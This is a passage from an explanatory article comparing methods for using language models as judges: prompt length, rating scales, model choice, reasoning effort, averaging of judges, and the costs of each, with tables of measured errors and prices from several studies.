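| Choice varied | Bias, sentiment | Bias, toxicity | Error, sentiment | Error, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

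For someone who wants accurate toxicity scores for individual sentences, the prompt and scale mattered more than the choice among these ten models.

In the third task, the judges used the true answers to 600 very hard exam questions to decide whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were correct. Reducing reasoning effort from medium to low lowered average accuracy from 96.5% to 96.4%. This doesn't show that reasoning is useless for judges, because no model had reasoning turned off and the task mostly requires comparing two answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not vary reasoning effort in the sentiment and toxicity tasks.

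Longer prompts made the judges stricter. The share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 81.3% to 52.4%, but much of that drop occurred because the judges also rejected more correct answers. The next table shows the number of errors each prompt produced in 12,000 verdicts. The counts for the two kinds of error are calculated from the reported totals and shares.

| Prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Errors on 553 consensus-labeled items | Errors on 47 hand-labeled items |
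|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 330 | 76 | 47 | 359 |
| Medium | 283 | 103 | 57 | 329 |
| Longest | 249 | 226 | 159 | 316 |

In the last two columns, longer prompts produced more errors on the 553 of 600 items whose label is the verdict that at least 90% of the 60 judge setups gave, but slightly fewer on the 47 items that people resolved by hand. The decrease on those 47 items is not statistically significant.

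The longest prompt also contains a rule that one critical error in the reasoning makes an answer incorrect, even if the final result looks right. A judge that applied this rule could disagree with the majority without making a mistake. The fall in overall accuracy from 96.6% to 96.0% is therefore weak evidence that detailed prompts make judges worse.

### Better models and combinations of models

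Model choice had the largest effect on the correctness task. Accuracy ranged from 94.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 97.9% for the open model gpt-oss-120b. On the hand-labeled items, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 33.7% and gpt-oss-120b reached 81.4%. Nearly all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors came from accepting wrong answers, possibly because a related Gemini model had written them.

No model was best throughout. GLM-5.3 ranked first of the ten models with four of the 12 combinations of toxicity prompt and scale, but ninth with two others. Paying for a larger model doesn't guarantee better judgments either. In Lail and Markham's tests, with the added sentence and eight scores averaged, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 85.8% accurate, compared with 83.4% for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

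Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked at whether more reasoning effort or a larger model removes particular errors. Using nine sets of human labels, they compared language-model judges with Jev, a much cheaper model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. On the 84 ratings where Jev was wrong and most confident, three inexpensive language models repeated its error 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They repeated it 97.2% of the time at high reasoning effort, and more expensive models from the same companies repeated it 94.8% of the time.

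Some of these may not be clear errors, since most came from items on which human raters disagreed. But on all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges also agreed more with one another than with the human labels, possibly because the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' prompts. If so, neither more thinking nor a larger model could supply those conventions.

Shared errors also limit the gains from combining models. Averaging the ratings of three of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's models, with the same prompt and scale, reduced bias by 28% on sentiment and 19% on toxicity, because some models rate too high and others too low. Averaging can't correct an error that all three make. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the median of several judges' scores was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which tested judges on debate speeches,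 found that combining three weak models improved agreement by about 5 points, while combining strong ones had no effect.

### Why do detailed prompts help in some studies and not in others?

The main reason is probably the information the extra text adds. On BIGGENBench, the criteria describe what a good response to that particular task looks like. In AgentJudgeBench, the rubric gives the scoring program's rules, and the longer toxicity prompts show how people scored similar sentences. A definition of sentiment gives a model little new information, and a judge that already has the true answer to an exam question doesn't need much else.

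The studies also started from different prompts. Yamauchi and colleagues compared prompts with full criteria to prompts with none, but even the shortest prompt in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment included the quality to rate and labels for points on the scale. Adding detail to a prompt that already states the task should produce a smaller gain.

Yamauchi and colleagues' judges date from 2024, and newer models may need less explanation. But the models' age can't be the whole reason, because one added sentence still improved GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3 points, and longer prompts helped the 2026 models on toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts, which makes sense for sentiment but not for toxicity, where the longest prompt cut the average error by about a quarter.

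### What the options cost

High reasoning effort can double the cost of judging. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges each gave about 5,000 verdicts, one criterion at a time. The costs below are approximate, calculated from Jev's cost of $0.063 and the reported multiples of it.

| Inexpensive model, and the larger one from the same company | Default effort | High effort | Larger model, default effort |
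|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra | $1.80 | $2.30 | $14.70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $20.50 | $42.50 | $62.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro | $4.20 | $5.90 | $4.20 |

The extra spending brought little clear benefit. At default effort, the inexpensive models were significantly more accurate than Jev in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in another four. At high effort, they were significantly more accurate in two and less accurate in three. The larger models were significantly more accurate in four and less accurate in two. Asking for all the criteria in one request saved money more effectively, cutting Gemini 3.8 Flash's bill to about $11.50 without changing the overall pattern of results.

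Averaging costs less per score if the provider charges for the prompt only once, which is why Lail and Markham paid only five times as much for eight scores as for one. When the criteria are clear, Yamauchi and colleagues recommend averaging scores without any written reasoning, since this matched chain-of-thought while generating far less text. A general criterion is cheaper still, because someone writes it once and it adds only a few tokens to each prompt. A reference answer also adds few tokens, but someone has to write one for every item.

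Human labels can easily cost more than the model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff paid raters an average of £9.95 an hour, and each rated 50 sentences in about ten minutes. At that rate, 15 ratings for each of 600 sentences would take 30 hours and cost about £300, before platform fees and discarded responses. Experts who can grade proofs or medical answers cost far more.

Prompt search needs human labels for both tuning and testing, whereas averaging and more thinking need them only to check that they helped. The search may still be worthwhile. HPSS raised the average correlation from about 0.41 to 0.52, a larger gain than averaging or a reference produced on BIGGENBench with full criteria, though HPSS was tested on different data. Most of the work in prompt search also comes at the start, while extra samples and longer reasoning add computation for every text the judge scores.
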